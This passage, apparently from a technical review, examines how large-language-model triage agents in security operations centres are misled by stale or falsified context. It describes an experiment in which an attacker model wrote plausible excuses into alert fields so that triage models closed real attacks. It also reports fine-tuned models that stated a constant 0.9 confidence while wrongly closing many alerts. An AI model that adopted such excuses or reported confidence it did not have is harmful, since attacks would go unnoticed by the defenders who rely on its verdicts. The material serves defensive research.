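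Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested claims that the model could check. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, each consisting of a function with a known flaw and its repaired version. A program analysed each function and wrote notes about risky operations, such as whether the code checks a number before using it. They then falsified some of the notes, either by reporting that a flawed function contained the missing check (a false assurance) or by reporting that a repaired function lacked a check it had (a false alarm). The model always received the full code, so it could refute either kind of false note by reading the function.

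False assurances led models to miss real flaws. DeepSeek's standard chat model found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven models tested later lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. With DeepSeek's model, they raised the share of repaired functions correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

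Comparing accuracy can understate the effect, since a model that flags almost every function will find most flaws whatever the notes say. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far a false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes on the same operations:

shift from a false assurance = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

shift from a false alarm = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

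Here P is the share of functions that receive the verdict. A shift of 0 means the false note had no more influence than a true one, and a negative shift means it backfired. Across seven models not used to develop the measure, the average shift was +0.11 for false assurances and −0.06 for false alarms. If context only made models more or less willing to report flaws, as in Shahriar and colleagues' results, the two shifts should have been about equal. The difference may arise because Liu and Gao's notes, unlike an author's job title, made specific claims that a model could check.

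DeepSeek's model disputed false alarms more often than false assurances, mainly because it was more likely to verify the alarms. In ordinary reviews, it disputed 80% of false alarms and only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The model seems to look for a check when a note claims it is missing, and to move on when a note claims it exists.

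The size of the effect varied between sets of functions. On a new set, the DeepSeek model's loss shrank to 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, which had resisted false assurances in the first set, lost 11 points. The notes were artificial, and real analysis tools make different mistakes.

"Authorised vulnerability scanner" is an assurance in this sense. If the pattern holds for alerts, an agent would be more likely to investigate a false warning about an address than a false label that calls it safe, so the errors that hide attacks would more often go unchecked. The pattern does not always hold, since the university SOC's agent accepted a false alarm about a SQL injection until an analyst told it to look at the traffic. The problem could also be worse for alerts than for code, because Liu and Gao's models could already see the contradicting line, whereas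 a triage agent may first have to decide to look up the lease, and an assurance gives it little reason to do so.

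## Confident explanations for wrong verdicts

An agent that wrongly closes the scanner alert also leaves a note explaining why, and an analyst who looks at the case later may read little else. Such a note might run as follows (it is constructed, like the rest of the example):

> The source address belongs to an authorised vulnerability scanner, according to the asset inventory. It tried to connect to several hundred machines, logged on to one as administrator and installed a service there, which is consistent with a scan that inspects machines from the inside. Verdict: benign. Confidence: 0.92.

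Every event in the note appears in the logs, and the inventory entry is genuine, although it is 14 months old. The note leaves out the lease record, and a reader could not tell this from its wording.

### From the label to the closing note

The experiments described so far did not follow an inventory label through a whole investigation, so part of the path from label to note is inference:

| Step on the scanner alert | Status | Closest evidence |
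|---|---|---|
| The label gives the agent a harmless explanation to start from | Inferred | Invented excuses in an alert's fields led models to close attacks |
| Later queries look for support, and the agent skips the lease | Inferred | Liu and Gao's code-review models rarely checked reassuring notes |
| If the agent does read the lease, it explains it away | Observed on other tasks and alerts | Models noticed a wrong number and still reported it, or read attack events and judged them harmless |
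| The note cites genuine events | Observed on other alerts | Models cited only events that were in their input |

The evidence for the starting explanation comes from Canale, who had a second model play the attacker. This model wrote text for the fields an intruder controls, such as a program's path or the justification for an access request. After each attempt, it received only the triage model's verdict and could try again. Without the attacker's text, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases. With it, the model closed 22% of the rest at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without the text and 17% of the rest with it, but its answers can vary between identical runs, so chance may explain part of that increase.

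The texts that worked gave reasons for the suspicious activity. One described a debugger as "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (site reliability engineering, the staff who keep services running). The prompt had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but this did not help against a plausible excuse. "Authorised vulnerability scanner" is also an excuse, and it comes from a source the model has more reason to trust.

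It is unknown whether agents then search mainly for evidence that supports their first guess. Tsegai and colleagues counted the searches that returned records but did not sort them by whether the agent was trying to test that guess or confirm it.

Even an agent that found the lease could interpret it to match the label, for example by assuming that the security team runs its scanner on a laptop, and then close the alert without checking that assumption.

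### Genuine events, wrong verdicts

In Canale's main test, 59 alerts showed the model at least one event from an attack. Flash-lite closed 31 of them and Gemini 4 closed 21. No answer cited an event that was absent from the alert, so software that checked the citations against the logs would have approved all of those closures.

A citation check can establish that an event happened, but not that the event favours one explanation over another. The connections, logon and new service fit an intruder as well as a scanner, so the case for closing the alert rests on the inventory entry alone. A citation check also cannot find a record that the note omits, so a reviewer would have to compare the note with everything the agent retrieved.

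The same thing happens with false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues describe a harmless alert about a successful mail login, which one agent in their multi-agent system investigated. The agent found seven logins by one user from one internal address within three minutes, decided they were too close together for a person, and called the alert an attack with a confidence of 0.95. All seven logins were real, but a mail program that keeps reconnecting leaves the same trace. The logs contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network.

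### What a stated confidence is worth

A SOC might hope that the confidence figure would give such mistakes away. That requires calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model states 0.9 on a hundred verdicts, about ninety of them are right. A common measure is the Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability in case i, oᵢ is 1 if the predicted outcome occurred and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of cases. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Canale's two commercial models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one did no better than always saying 50%. The Brier score also depends on how well the stated probabilities separate easy cases from hard ones, so it does not measure calibration alone.

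More than half of flash-lite's wrong closures came with a stated confidence of 0.9 or higher. Canale also ran the model under a rule that let it close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. It still closed 17 of the 31 attack alerts that it had closed without the rule.

Canale's small fine-tuned models show how a model's stated confidence can become meaningless. Canale trained Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,208 alerts from the simulated company. In the first stage, supervised training, the model learned to reproduce an example answer for each alert, which included a verdict, a list of events and a confidence. The confidence was 0.9 in every example. Because this training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, the model learned to write "0.9" whatever the alert contained.

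The second stage, reinforcement learning, did not correct this. The model produced several answers to each alert, and training shifted it towards the ones with the highest reward. The reward covered the verdict and the cited events but had no term for confidence. If all the answers gave a confidence of 0.9, there was also no answer with a different confidence to favour.

That reward may also have encouraged closures. For an alert that is an attack with probability p, the verdict part of the reward was worth on average:

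closing the alert: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

sending it to review: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing an alert has the higher expected reward whenever p, the probability that the alert is an attack, is below 0.4. A model that followed this incentive would close an alert it rated 35% likely to be an attack and still state a confidence of 0.9. Canale offers this as a hypothesis, since the model's estimate of p can't be inferred from a constant stated confidence.

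After one round of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of 83 attack alerts of types absent from training. Six versions with added reinforcement learning wrongly closed between 43% and 86%, while a second supervised round without reinforcement learning reduced the share to 13%. All of these models stated a confidence of 0.9 throughout, so a rule requiring 0.9 to close an alert stopped none of them. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, rather than from its text, and adjusting it on alerts with known answers, but did not test this.

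### Confidence and reasoning when the context is false

None of the triage studies compared models' stated confidence under true and false enrichment, but Canale's cover stories offer some evidence. Requiring a confidence of 0.9 reduced the attacker's success rate from 56% to 30% with flash-lite and from 17% to 8% with Gemini 4. The remaining successes show that misleading context can produce a wrong verdict with high confidence. The attacker's texts were developed through several rounds of trial and error, so these rates are weak evidence about the effect of an ordinary outdated record.

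ClashEval found that confident models were harder to mislead, but it measured their confidence before they read the false document. Any confidence figure an agent gives for the scanner alert already reflects the inventory entry, so the finding offers little reassurance here.

Written reasoning is a poor substitute for a reliable confidence figure, since Yang and colleagues' agents often wrote that a result looked wrong and still reported it. A list of cited events also doesn't show which record decided the verdict. Testing that requires removing or changing one record and running the alert again. Canale did this with the identity tables, and flash-lite missed more attacks without them. If removing the inventory entry changed the scanner alert's verdict from "benign" to "needs review", that would show that the closure depended on the entry, even if the note was mostly about connections and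 logons.

### Asking the model to check itself

An obvious remedy is to have the model review its own answer. Two of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested on ALERT-BENCH, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, did so, and both made more errors after the review than before it:

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 16 | 25 |
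| Right decisions turned into errors | 79 | 132 |
| F1 before review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

F1 here penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The two designs failed in different ways. Self-Refine turned 73 closures into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into closures, and the attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

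The published totals imply that Self-Refine was wrong on about 117 of the 1,247 alerts before its review. The review reversed 14% of those wrong decisions and 7% of the right ones. For Chain-of-Verification, the figures are about 21% and 12%. Both designs were more likely to reverse a mistake than a correct decision, but correct decisions outnumbered mistakes by more than nine to one, so the reviews introduced more errors than they fixed.

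The grounds were weak largely because the review added little evidence. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new record. It reread the same text, along with its earlier reasoning, and interpreted it differently. If the first answer misread a record, the review starts from that misreading. An instruction to look for faults can also push a model to change a correct answer.

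If the agent reviewed its verdict on the scanner alert by only rereading its input, it could notice the lease only if it had already fetched it. Otherwise, it would find an inventory entry that supports the verdict and no reason to doubt it. Asking the model to verify specific claims worked better in Liu and Gao's study, where the model already had the code that settled each claim. Models newer than GPT-4.1 may also review themselves better.

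### Analysts who follow wrong advice

When the agent gets a case wrong, the analyst who reads its note is often the last safeguard. In a SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than twenty times (Help Net Security, *The best defense against AI attacks*, 2026). These figures include only the errors that respondents noticed. Checking AI output also takes time, a complaint that Nath, Huang and colleagues found when they analyzed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work (*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, 2026).

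*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is the strongest of the few controlled studies, though it is a Microsoft researcher's test of a Microsoft product. It randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. In the first group, 52 analysts worked unaided. In the second, 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short justification. In the third, 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority, without knowing that an agent was involved.

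The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some. For a malicious email, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a justification that suited the content. An email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, got the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue contained one malicious email wrongly marked as harmless and one harmless email wrongly marked as malicious. The analysts could see the full text, screenshots and web addresses of every email.

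| Email | Agent's verdict | Error rate, analysts who saw the verdict | Error rate, unaided analysts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Right | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Wrong ("malicious") | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious | Wrong ("not malicious") | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

A false clearance raised the share of analysts who missed the attack from 17% (about 9 of 52) to 46% (about 26 of 56). A false alarm made no significant difference. Liu and Gao found the same asymmetry in code review.

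The analysts had good reason to defer to the agent. Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were about 95% correct, which was true of their queues. The analysts earned one point for each harmless email they identified and four for each malicious one. Seeing the verdicts gained them about four points on the 19 harmless emails and lost them just over one point on the malicious email the agent had wrongly cleared. A real SOC may lose far more than four times as much from a missed attack as from a false alarm, in which case the same deference would do more harm than good.

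Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared, because they will mostly agree with it. That saves work but also removes the 54% chance that an analyst catches a false clearance. The unaided group caught 83% of the same kind of email, which suggests that reviewers catch more errors when they have not seen the verdict. The experiment changed the verdict and the justification together, so it cannot show which of them persuaded people. Each analyst also saw only one false clearance, and the emails were simpler than an alert with several log sources.

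Wording probably affects whether people accept a verdict. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants triaged a sequence of simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. They accepted its recommendations more often when it phrased them assertively than when it hedged, and some cited its tone as their reason. Participants who met errors early stayed sceptical after the tool improved, while others accepted almost everything after a run of correct advice. The paper does not report the size of the wording effect, and only some participants were professional analysts. Still, it suggests that a word such as "confirmed" in the university SOC agent's report could influence the reader as well as later agents.

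People who use a language model can do better on some security tasks and still make the same mistakes as each other on others. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students who worked unaided with 10 who could use any language model. The students with a model were better at recognising phishing and ranking passwords, but on a harder task they often recommended redundancy (spare capacity) against threats it does little to stop. The groups were small, and the researchers did not plant wrong advice.

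The form of the explanation may also help or hinder a sceptical reader. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judge 16 simulated alerts each, four with each style of explanation. Participants were right 65% of the time with confidence bars, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with confidence plus an optional rationale. They read the written rationales fastest, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The study had no unaided group and did not separate right advice from wrong, so it shows which styles did better overall but not which ones protect against a false verdict.

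For the scanner alert, a counterfactual might read "without the inventory entry, this alert would go to an analyst". This would point the reader to the one record worth checking, which is hard to spot among the genuine events in the constructed note. The counterfactual is trustworthy only if the software has rerun the alert without the entry; otherwise it is another model-generated claim about the model's own reasoning.

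## Calculating how much weight an enrichment record deserves

Rerunning the scanner alert without the inventory entry can show whether the verdict depended on that entry, but not whether it should have. That depends on how likely the entry is to be current, how strongly the logs point to an attack, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### A prior and evidence about each source

Pham Van and Tran treat a context-memory conflict as a decision under uncertainty. A system scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If its most probable answer is right with probability q, giving that answer scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so the system should answer if q is above one half and decline otherwise.

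Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows what q depends on. For a conflict it gives:

odds that the text is right and not the model = (ρ_c / ρ_m) × P(E | text right) / P(E | model right)

Here ρ_c is the share of conflicts in which the text is right, ρ_m is the share in which the model is right, and E is the evidence the system has. The first factor is the prior odds, which depend on where the system runs. The second is how many times more likely the evidence is if the text is right than if the model is right. If the text is right in 80% of conflicts and the model in 10%, with both wrong in the rest, the prior odds are 8 to 1 for the text. Evidence that is four times more likely when the model is right reduces the odds to 2 to 1.

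A fixed rule, such as "follow the text", ignores the prior. If π is the share of texts that are right, the rule's average score is:

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

A fixed rule's score is a straight line in π, the proportion of texts that are right, running from S(0) when every text is wrong to S(1) when every text is right. A system that knew π could use the best rule for each value. Its scores would form a curve that bends upwards and never falls below any of the lines, so a fixed rule scores lower wherever it is not already the best choice. The proof assumes that deployments differ only in how often the text is right, and that right texts look the same in every deployment, as do wrong texts.

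### Four versions of the same question

GRACE, the benchmark that Pham Van and Tran built to test this, keeps a question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. The main results cover 675 questions in four versions each. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The results below are for Qwen3.5-35B, and the scanner equivalents are a loose analogy:

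| Context state | Supplied facts | Scanner equivalent | Plain reader | Astute RAG | Pham Van and Tran's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Lead to the right answer | A correct inventory entry | 70.5 | 40.1 | 64.3 |
| Broken | One needed fact is missing | No inventory entry | 37.3 | 24.6 | 44.1 |
| Wrong branch | Lead to a wrong answer | An outdated entry alone | −63.9 | −8.4 | 17.9 |
| Competing | Lead to both answers | An outdated entry and a record that corrects it | 46.5 | 30.4 | 55.0 |
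| All four | | | 22.6 | 21.7 | 45.3 |

The plain reader is a single call in which the model may use both the facts and its own knowledge. Astute RAG starts from the model's memory, which protects it from wrong facts but makes it miss many right ones. The plain reader does better when more than about 65% of the texts are right, and Astute RAG does better below that share. None of the thirteen existing methods that Pham Van and Tran tested did well on both clean and wrong-branch facts.

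The paper's own system first asks the model six times to write short notes on what it has learned. Learned information tends to recur in every run, while guesses appear in only some. A small trained network gives each note a confidence score. The model then reports the supplied facts and its own knowledge separately, and a trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The operator states π, and the selector multiplies the odds of any answer taken from the supplied facts by the odds of π divided by the odds of 0.25, the share of right texts in its training data. Such an answer with a probability of 60% at π = 0.25 falls to 33% at π = 0.10, and the system then declines to give it.

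When the researchers mixed clean and wrong-branch questions and told the system the true share, the system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points and was never significantly worse. Anyone deploying it would have to estimate that share, but a rough estimate may be enough, since the overall score on GRACE hardly changed as π varied from 0.1 to 0.5.

The system did less well on other tests. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents were altered, its Llama version did worse than a method that ignores the document. The selector had learned from graph facts, and on these passages it gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader.

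In triage, as with the housing questions, a model can't rely on its memory, which doesn't include who holds an internal address today. The logs therefore have to be the second source in the calculation.

### Methods that amplify the context

Another group of methods changes how the model picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding (CAD) when the main worry was that models ignored the text they received. The software runs the model twice, with and without the text, and combines the scores of each possible next token:

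adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the text − α × score without it

One of Shi and colleagues' questions is how many World Cups Argentina has won. The supplied text lists three, but the model remembers only two. Suppose, with invented scores, that "Two" gets 6 without the text and 5 with it, while "Three" gets 2 without it and 4 with it. The model would answer "Two" in both cases. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 for "Two" and 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 for "Three", so the model would answer "Three". In their tests, this adjustment raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on name-swapping questions, where the right answer is the one given in the altered passage.

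The weight α is the same for every question, which does harm when the text and the model's memory already agree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, set it separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the text. This quantity is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The effect shows in the accuracy of Llama 3 8B:

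| Questions | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-swapping | 47.8% | 77.9% | 62.3% |
| Trivia with a correct passage | 85.7% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| Average of six question sets | 60.4% | 49.1% | 62.5% |

AdaCAD gains less than CAD on name-swapping questions but avoids most of CAD's losses elsewhere. These tests either supplied good passages or treated a false passage as the truth, so they don't show what happens when the passage is wrong and the model is right.

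GRACE can. On 267 wrong-branch questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with no supplied facts, the methods did as follows:

| Method | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 16.5% | 51.3% | 32.2% |

Amplification turned refusals into wrong answers. When the facts were correct, AdaCAD was right on 92.8% of the same kind of question, compared with 81.1% for the plain reader. Based on the published scores for Llama, it is more accurate than the plain reader only when at least about 79% of the texts are correct.

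A large divergence shows only that the text and the model disagree strongly, because the measure is symmetric and stays the same when the two sets of predictions are swapped. In the GRACE test, AdaCAD's average weight on wrong texts was 0.345 when the model knew the answer and 0.343 when it did not. AdaCAD also did worst on the third of wrong texts it weighted most heavily, scoring −79.1, compared with −38.2 on the third it weighted least.

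That comparison used only wrong texts, so it tests only part of the theory. The weight was slightly higher for wrong texts than for right ones, which makes it a weak warning sign. These results are for the weight at the first token of each answer. When Pham Van and Tran averaged the weight over all the tokens, AdaCAD's score no longer fell as the weight rose.

Later variants address other weaknesses. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) falls back on the model's own prediction when the retrieved text seems to add nothing, but a wrong text usually changes the prediction, so the method would probably still use it. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is based on the premise that a system with several documents must choose among sources as well as judge its confidence, which is closer to the problem in triage. On the scanner alert, plain CAD would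 amplify the inventory entry and, if the agent had fetched it, the lease record.

### How reliability falls with age

The missing quantity for the scanner's inventory entry is its source reliability r, the probability that it is still correct. A simple assumption is that r halves over a fixed period h, the half-life:

r = 2^(−age / h)

If we assume, for example, a half-life of 14 months, an entry confirmed a month ago has r = 0.95, and one confirmed 14 months ago has r = 0.50.

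The same formula already ranks search results by age. The system in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) multiplies it by a weight and adds it to a relevance score, with a default half-life of 14 days. But using one half-life for everything works badly. In a medical example from *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), applying a single 90-day scale to a patient's file ranks 100-day-old blood pressure readings above a genetic test result that is still true. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) sorts queries into classes, from historical facts to live traffic, and fits most of the half-lives by fetching pages again after an hour, 12 hours, a day and a week. A SOC could do something similar by comparing old copies of its inventory with the lease records. On networks that reassign addresses daily,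 it would find a half-life far shorter than 14 months for any entry filed under an address.

Steady halving is also the wrong shape for some records. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, worked on MISP, an open-source platform on which organisations share threat intelligence. They point out that an attacker's address is likely to stay in use for the first hours after a sighting, and then becomes a poor indicator quickly once defenders block it and the provider gives it to someone else. Exponential decay does the opposite, with its steepest fall at the start. They proposed:

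score = base score × (1 − (t / τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time since the last sighting, τ is the time at which the score reaches zero, and δ controls the shape of the decay. With τ = 7 days and δ = 0.5, the score keeps 98% of its starting value after one day, 75% after three and a half, and 27% after six. The base score reflects trust in the contributor, and a new sighting resets the clock. The score is for deciding when to drop an indicator, so it cannot be used as a probability without further checks.

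*Chronofy* (2026) compared five decay formulas on a dataset of political events and kept the exponential one because it has a single, easily interpreted setting, although another did slightly better on some measures. Its main caveat, that no smooth curve captures a sudden change, also applies to inventories. If the security team retired the scanner on a particular day, the entry was right until then and wrong afterwards. The formula describes the average over many entries whose dates of change are unknown.

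### The scanner alert in numbers

All the inputs to the scanner calculation are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts fit together:

| Assumed quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of such alerts that are attacks, before looking at the evidence | 2% |
| How much likelier the logged activity is in an attack than in a harmless case | 40 times |
| A current record shows the scanner label | In 2% of attacks and 60% of harmless cases |
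| A stale record shows the scanner label | In 30% of either |
| Half-life of an inventory entry | 14 months |
| Cost of a missed attack | 20 analyst reviews |
| The lease names a different device | With 1% of current records and 60% of stale ones |

A prior of 2% is plausible because attacks are rare among alerts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small network with a million log records and two attempted intrusions a day. Even if the detector caught both, 100 false alarms a day would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were real. The figure varies a great deal, and attacks made up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH.

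A 2% chance of an attack corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.020. The activity in the logs multiplies the odds by 40, which gives 0.82, so with no inventory entry the chance of an attack is 45%.

The label can now lower that figure by an amount that depends on r. The label appears with probability 0.02r + 0.30(1 − r) in an attack and 0.60r + 0.30(1 − r) in a harmless case. The 0.02 allows for an intruder who has taken over the real scanner. The 0.30 is the same in both cases because a stale label describes whoever held the address before.

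For the one-month-old entry, the label has a probability of 0.034 in an attack and 0.585 in a harmless case. The label is therefore about 17 times as likely in a harmless case, and the chance of an attack drops from 45% to 4.5%. For the 14-month-old entry, the probabilities are 0.16 and 0.45. The label is less than three times as likely in a harmless case, so the chance of an attack drops only to 22%.

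### When closing is worth the risk

If the chance of an attack is p and a missed attack is as bad as 20 reviews, closing the alert has an expected loss of 20p reviews, while escalating it has a loss of one. The agent should therefore close the alert when p is below 1/20, or 5%. That means closing it when relying on the one-month-old entry and escalating it when relying on the 14-month-old one. With these numbers, the entry justifies closing for only about 1.3 months after someone last confirmed it.

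Pham Van and Tran's rule is to answer whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, because their scoring penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. Here the agent needs to be at least 95% sure that the activity is harmless. Tsegai and colleagues include a similar asymmetry in the prompt for the model that gives the final verdict. The prompt calls for either evidence that explains the activity as harmless or an alert with no sign of an attacker. An old scanner label could satisfy that instruction because it explains the activity.

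The 5% threshold depends on how much worse a missed attack is assumed to be than a review. If it were 100 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%, and even an inventory entry known to be current would not be enough to close the alert, since it leaves a 2.6% chance of an attack. The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every attack that reaches the queue. If they caught four in five, escalation would be less useful and the threshold would rise to about 6%.

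### The lease as evidence about the inventory entry

The lease record names a laptop, which helps show whether the inventory entry is stale, because stale entries often disagree with the lease and current ones rarely do. The record is not direct evidence of an intruder.

Bayes' rule applies to the entry first. For the one-month-old entry, the probability that it is current falls from 95% to 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60), or 24%. For the 14-month-old entry, it falls from 50% to under 2%. Putting these new values of r into the same formulas gives the third row below:

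| Evidence | Entry one month old | Entry 14 months old |
|---|---|---|
| Logged activity only | 45% | 45% |
| Activity and scanner label | 4.5% | 22% |
| Activity, label and a lease that names another device | 34% | 44% |
| Activity, label and a lease that names the scanner | 3.4% | 14% |

Logs can therefore be evidence about both the attack and the enrichment. With the old entry, the lease removes almost all of the label's influence, and the chance of an attack returns nearly to what the activity alone suggested. A recent entry also loses most of its influence, which a rule based only on age would miss. An agent would misread the lease if it weighed the inventory's "scanner" label against the lease's "laptop" record as evidence of whether the activity is malicious, because the lease alone is little evidence of that.

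The table also shows when looking up the lease is worthwhile. For the recent entry, the choice between closing and escalating depends on the lease. The lease would contradict the entry in roughly 4% of such alerts, and checking it saves about a fifth of a review per alert on average, far more effort than an automatic query takes. For the old entry, the agent should escalate whatever the lease shows, although the result still helps the analyst.

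### Where the calculation can go wrong

Multiplying ratios is valid only if the agent does not count the same evidence twice. Suppose an alert tag and an old ticket repeat the 14-month-old label. An agent that treated the label, tag and ticket as independent would apply the ratio three times, and its estimated chance of an attack would fall from 22% to 3.5%, below the closing threshold. The software has to trace each label to its origin and count it once.

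Other assumptions may fail in the opposite direction. The example assumes that, among current entries and among outdated ones, a lease mismatch is equally common in attacks and harmless cases. But an intruder who plugs an unknown device into the network creates a new lease, so a mismatch might be a sign of an attack, and the true probability could then exceed 45%. The example also assumes that intruders do not seek out addresses with reassuring labels. An intruder who has read the inventory might do so, and the label would then deserve less weight.

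A SOC could estimate how reliable its enrichment entries are by checking a random sample against the devices they describe. If 5 of 100 recent entries were wrong, the true share of correct entries could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. The chance of an attack, given the label, would then be between 3.4% and 6.8%, so a sample of 100 would not be enough to decide whether to close the scanner alert.

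*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes how to estimate reliability without verified answers. The method first weights all sources equally and takes a weighted vote on each of many questions. It then scores each source against the winning answers, adjusts the weights and repeats until they stop changing. In a SOC, copies of the inventory would vote the same way, so the single log that contradicts them could end up with the lowest weight.

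The 40-to-1 ratio for the activity is just as hard to pin down. Canale used a rough substitute in the detection software of the simulated company, which discounts each signal by how often its rule fires:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's score and f is the number of times a day the rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 from a rule that fires 40 times a day counts for 0.16. This discount produced 30 false positives a day, compared with about 290 under a milder discount, and the software still found 62% of attacks. However, the discount reflects how common a signal is, and a common signal can still be much more common in attacks than in harmless activity.

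Logs can also be missing or forged. After a failed lease lookup, the agent should leave r unchanged. An intruder who sets an address by hand may leave no lease, and one who controls the DHCP server could write a false lease that supports the scanner label. Text that an intruder can enter, such as the justification for an access request, should get a ratio near 1, because an attacker and an honest engineer are both likely to write something plausible.

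The experiments supporting the method used questions with one correct answer each, where supplied facts conflicted with a model's memory. None tested whether a model can supply sensible ratios for a security alert, and the selector's poor calibration on ClashEval suggests that probabilities learned on one kind of material may not carry over to another. A SOC that wanted to use the method could do the arithmetic in ordinary software and compare its predictions with alerts whose outcome it already knows.

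## Source labels, prompts and training against misplaced trust

To weigh a record as described above, a triage agent needs its age and origin, but many agents receive neither. A security team can add this information to the model's input, score the credibility of its sources, tell the model which evidence to prefer, or train the model to handle conflicts better. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on factual questions and threat reports. None of the tests below used live alerts, so the results help rank the remedies but don't show how well each would work in a SOC.

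### Labels on each record

Yang and colleagues attached labels to the false web-search results from their experiment on unreliable tools and told six models to take the labels into account. Some labels named a source, and others rated the result's reliability with a number or a word:

| Label on the false result | Average adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X | 72.4%, 72.2%, 72.0%, 71.1% |
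| Reliability 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95 | 71.5%, 71.8%, 73.7% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |

On questions where both conditions delivered the false answer, "Low" cut adoption by 4.0 percentage points compared with no label, while "High" made no significant difference. The 4.4-point gap between "Low" and "High" is the clearest evidence that the models used the labels, because both came with the same instruction. The instruction alone may explain part of the other reductions. GPT-OSS 20B adopted 81.4% of the false answers without labels and 66.8% to 74.6% with them, even when the label was "High". With that model excluded, naming a source lowered average adoption by only one to three points.

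The models barely distinguished Reuters from Reddit, and the difference between the 0.10 and 0.95 labels was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with a "Low" label, the models adopted about seven in ten false answers. The researchers labelled only false results, so they did not measure how often a mistaken "Low" would lead a model to reject a correct result. Such rejections matter in a SOC, where most enrichment is correct.

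In the scanner example, an agent's software might pass the inventory entry to the model like this:

> Asset: authorised vulnerability scanner

A labelled version (also constructed) would give the model much more to work with:

> Asset inventory entry, found by looking up the internal address
>
> Content: authorised vulnerability scanner
>
> Last confirmed: 14 months before this alert
>
> Address holder at the time of this alert: a laptop (DHCP lease)
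>
> Reliability for this alert: LOW, because the lease names a different device

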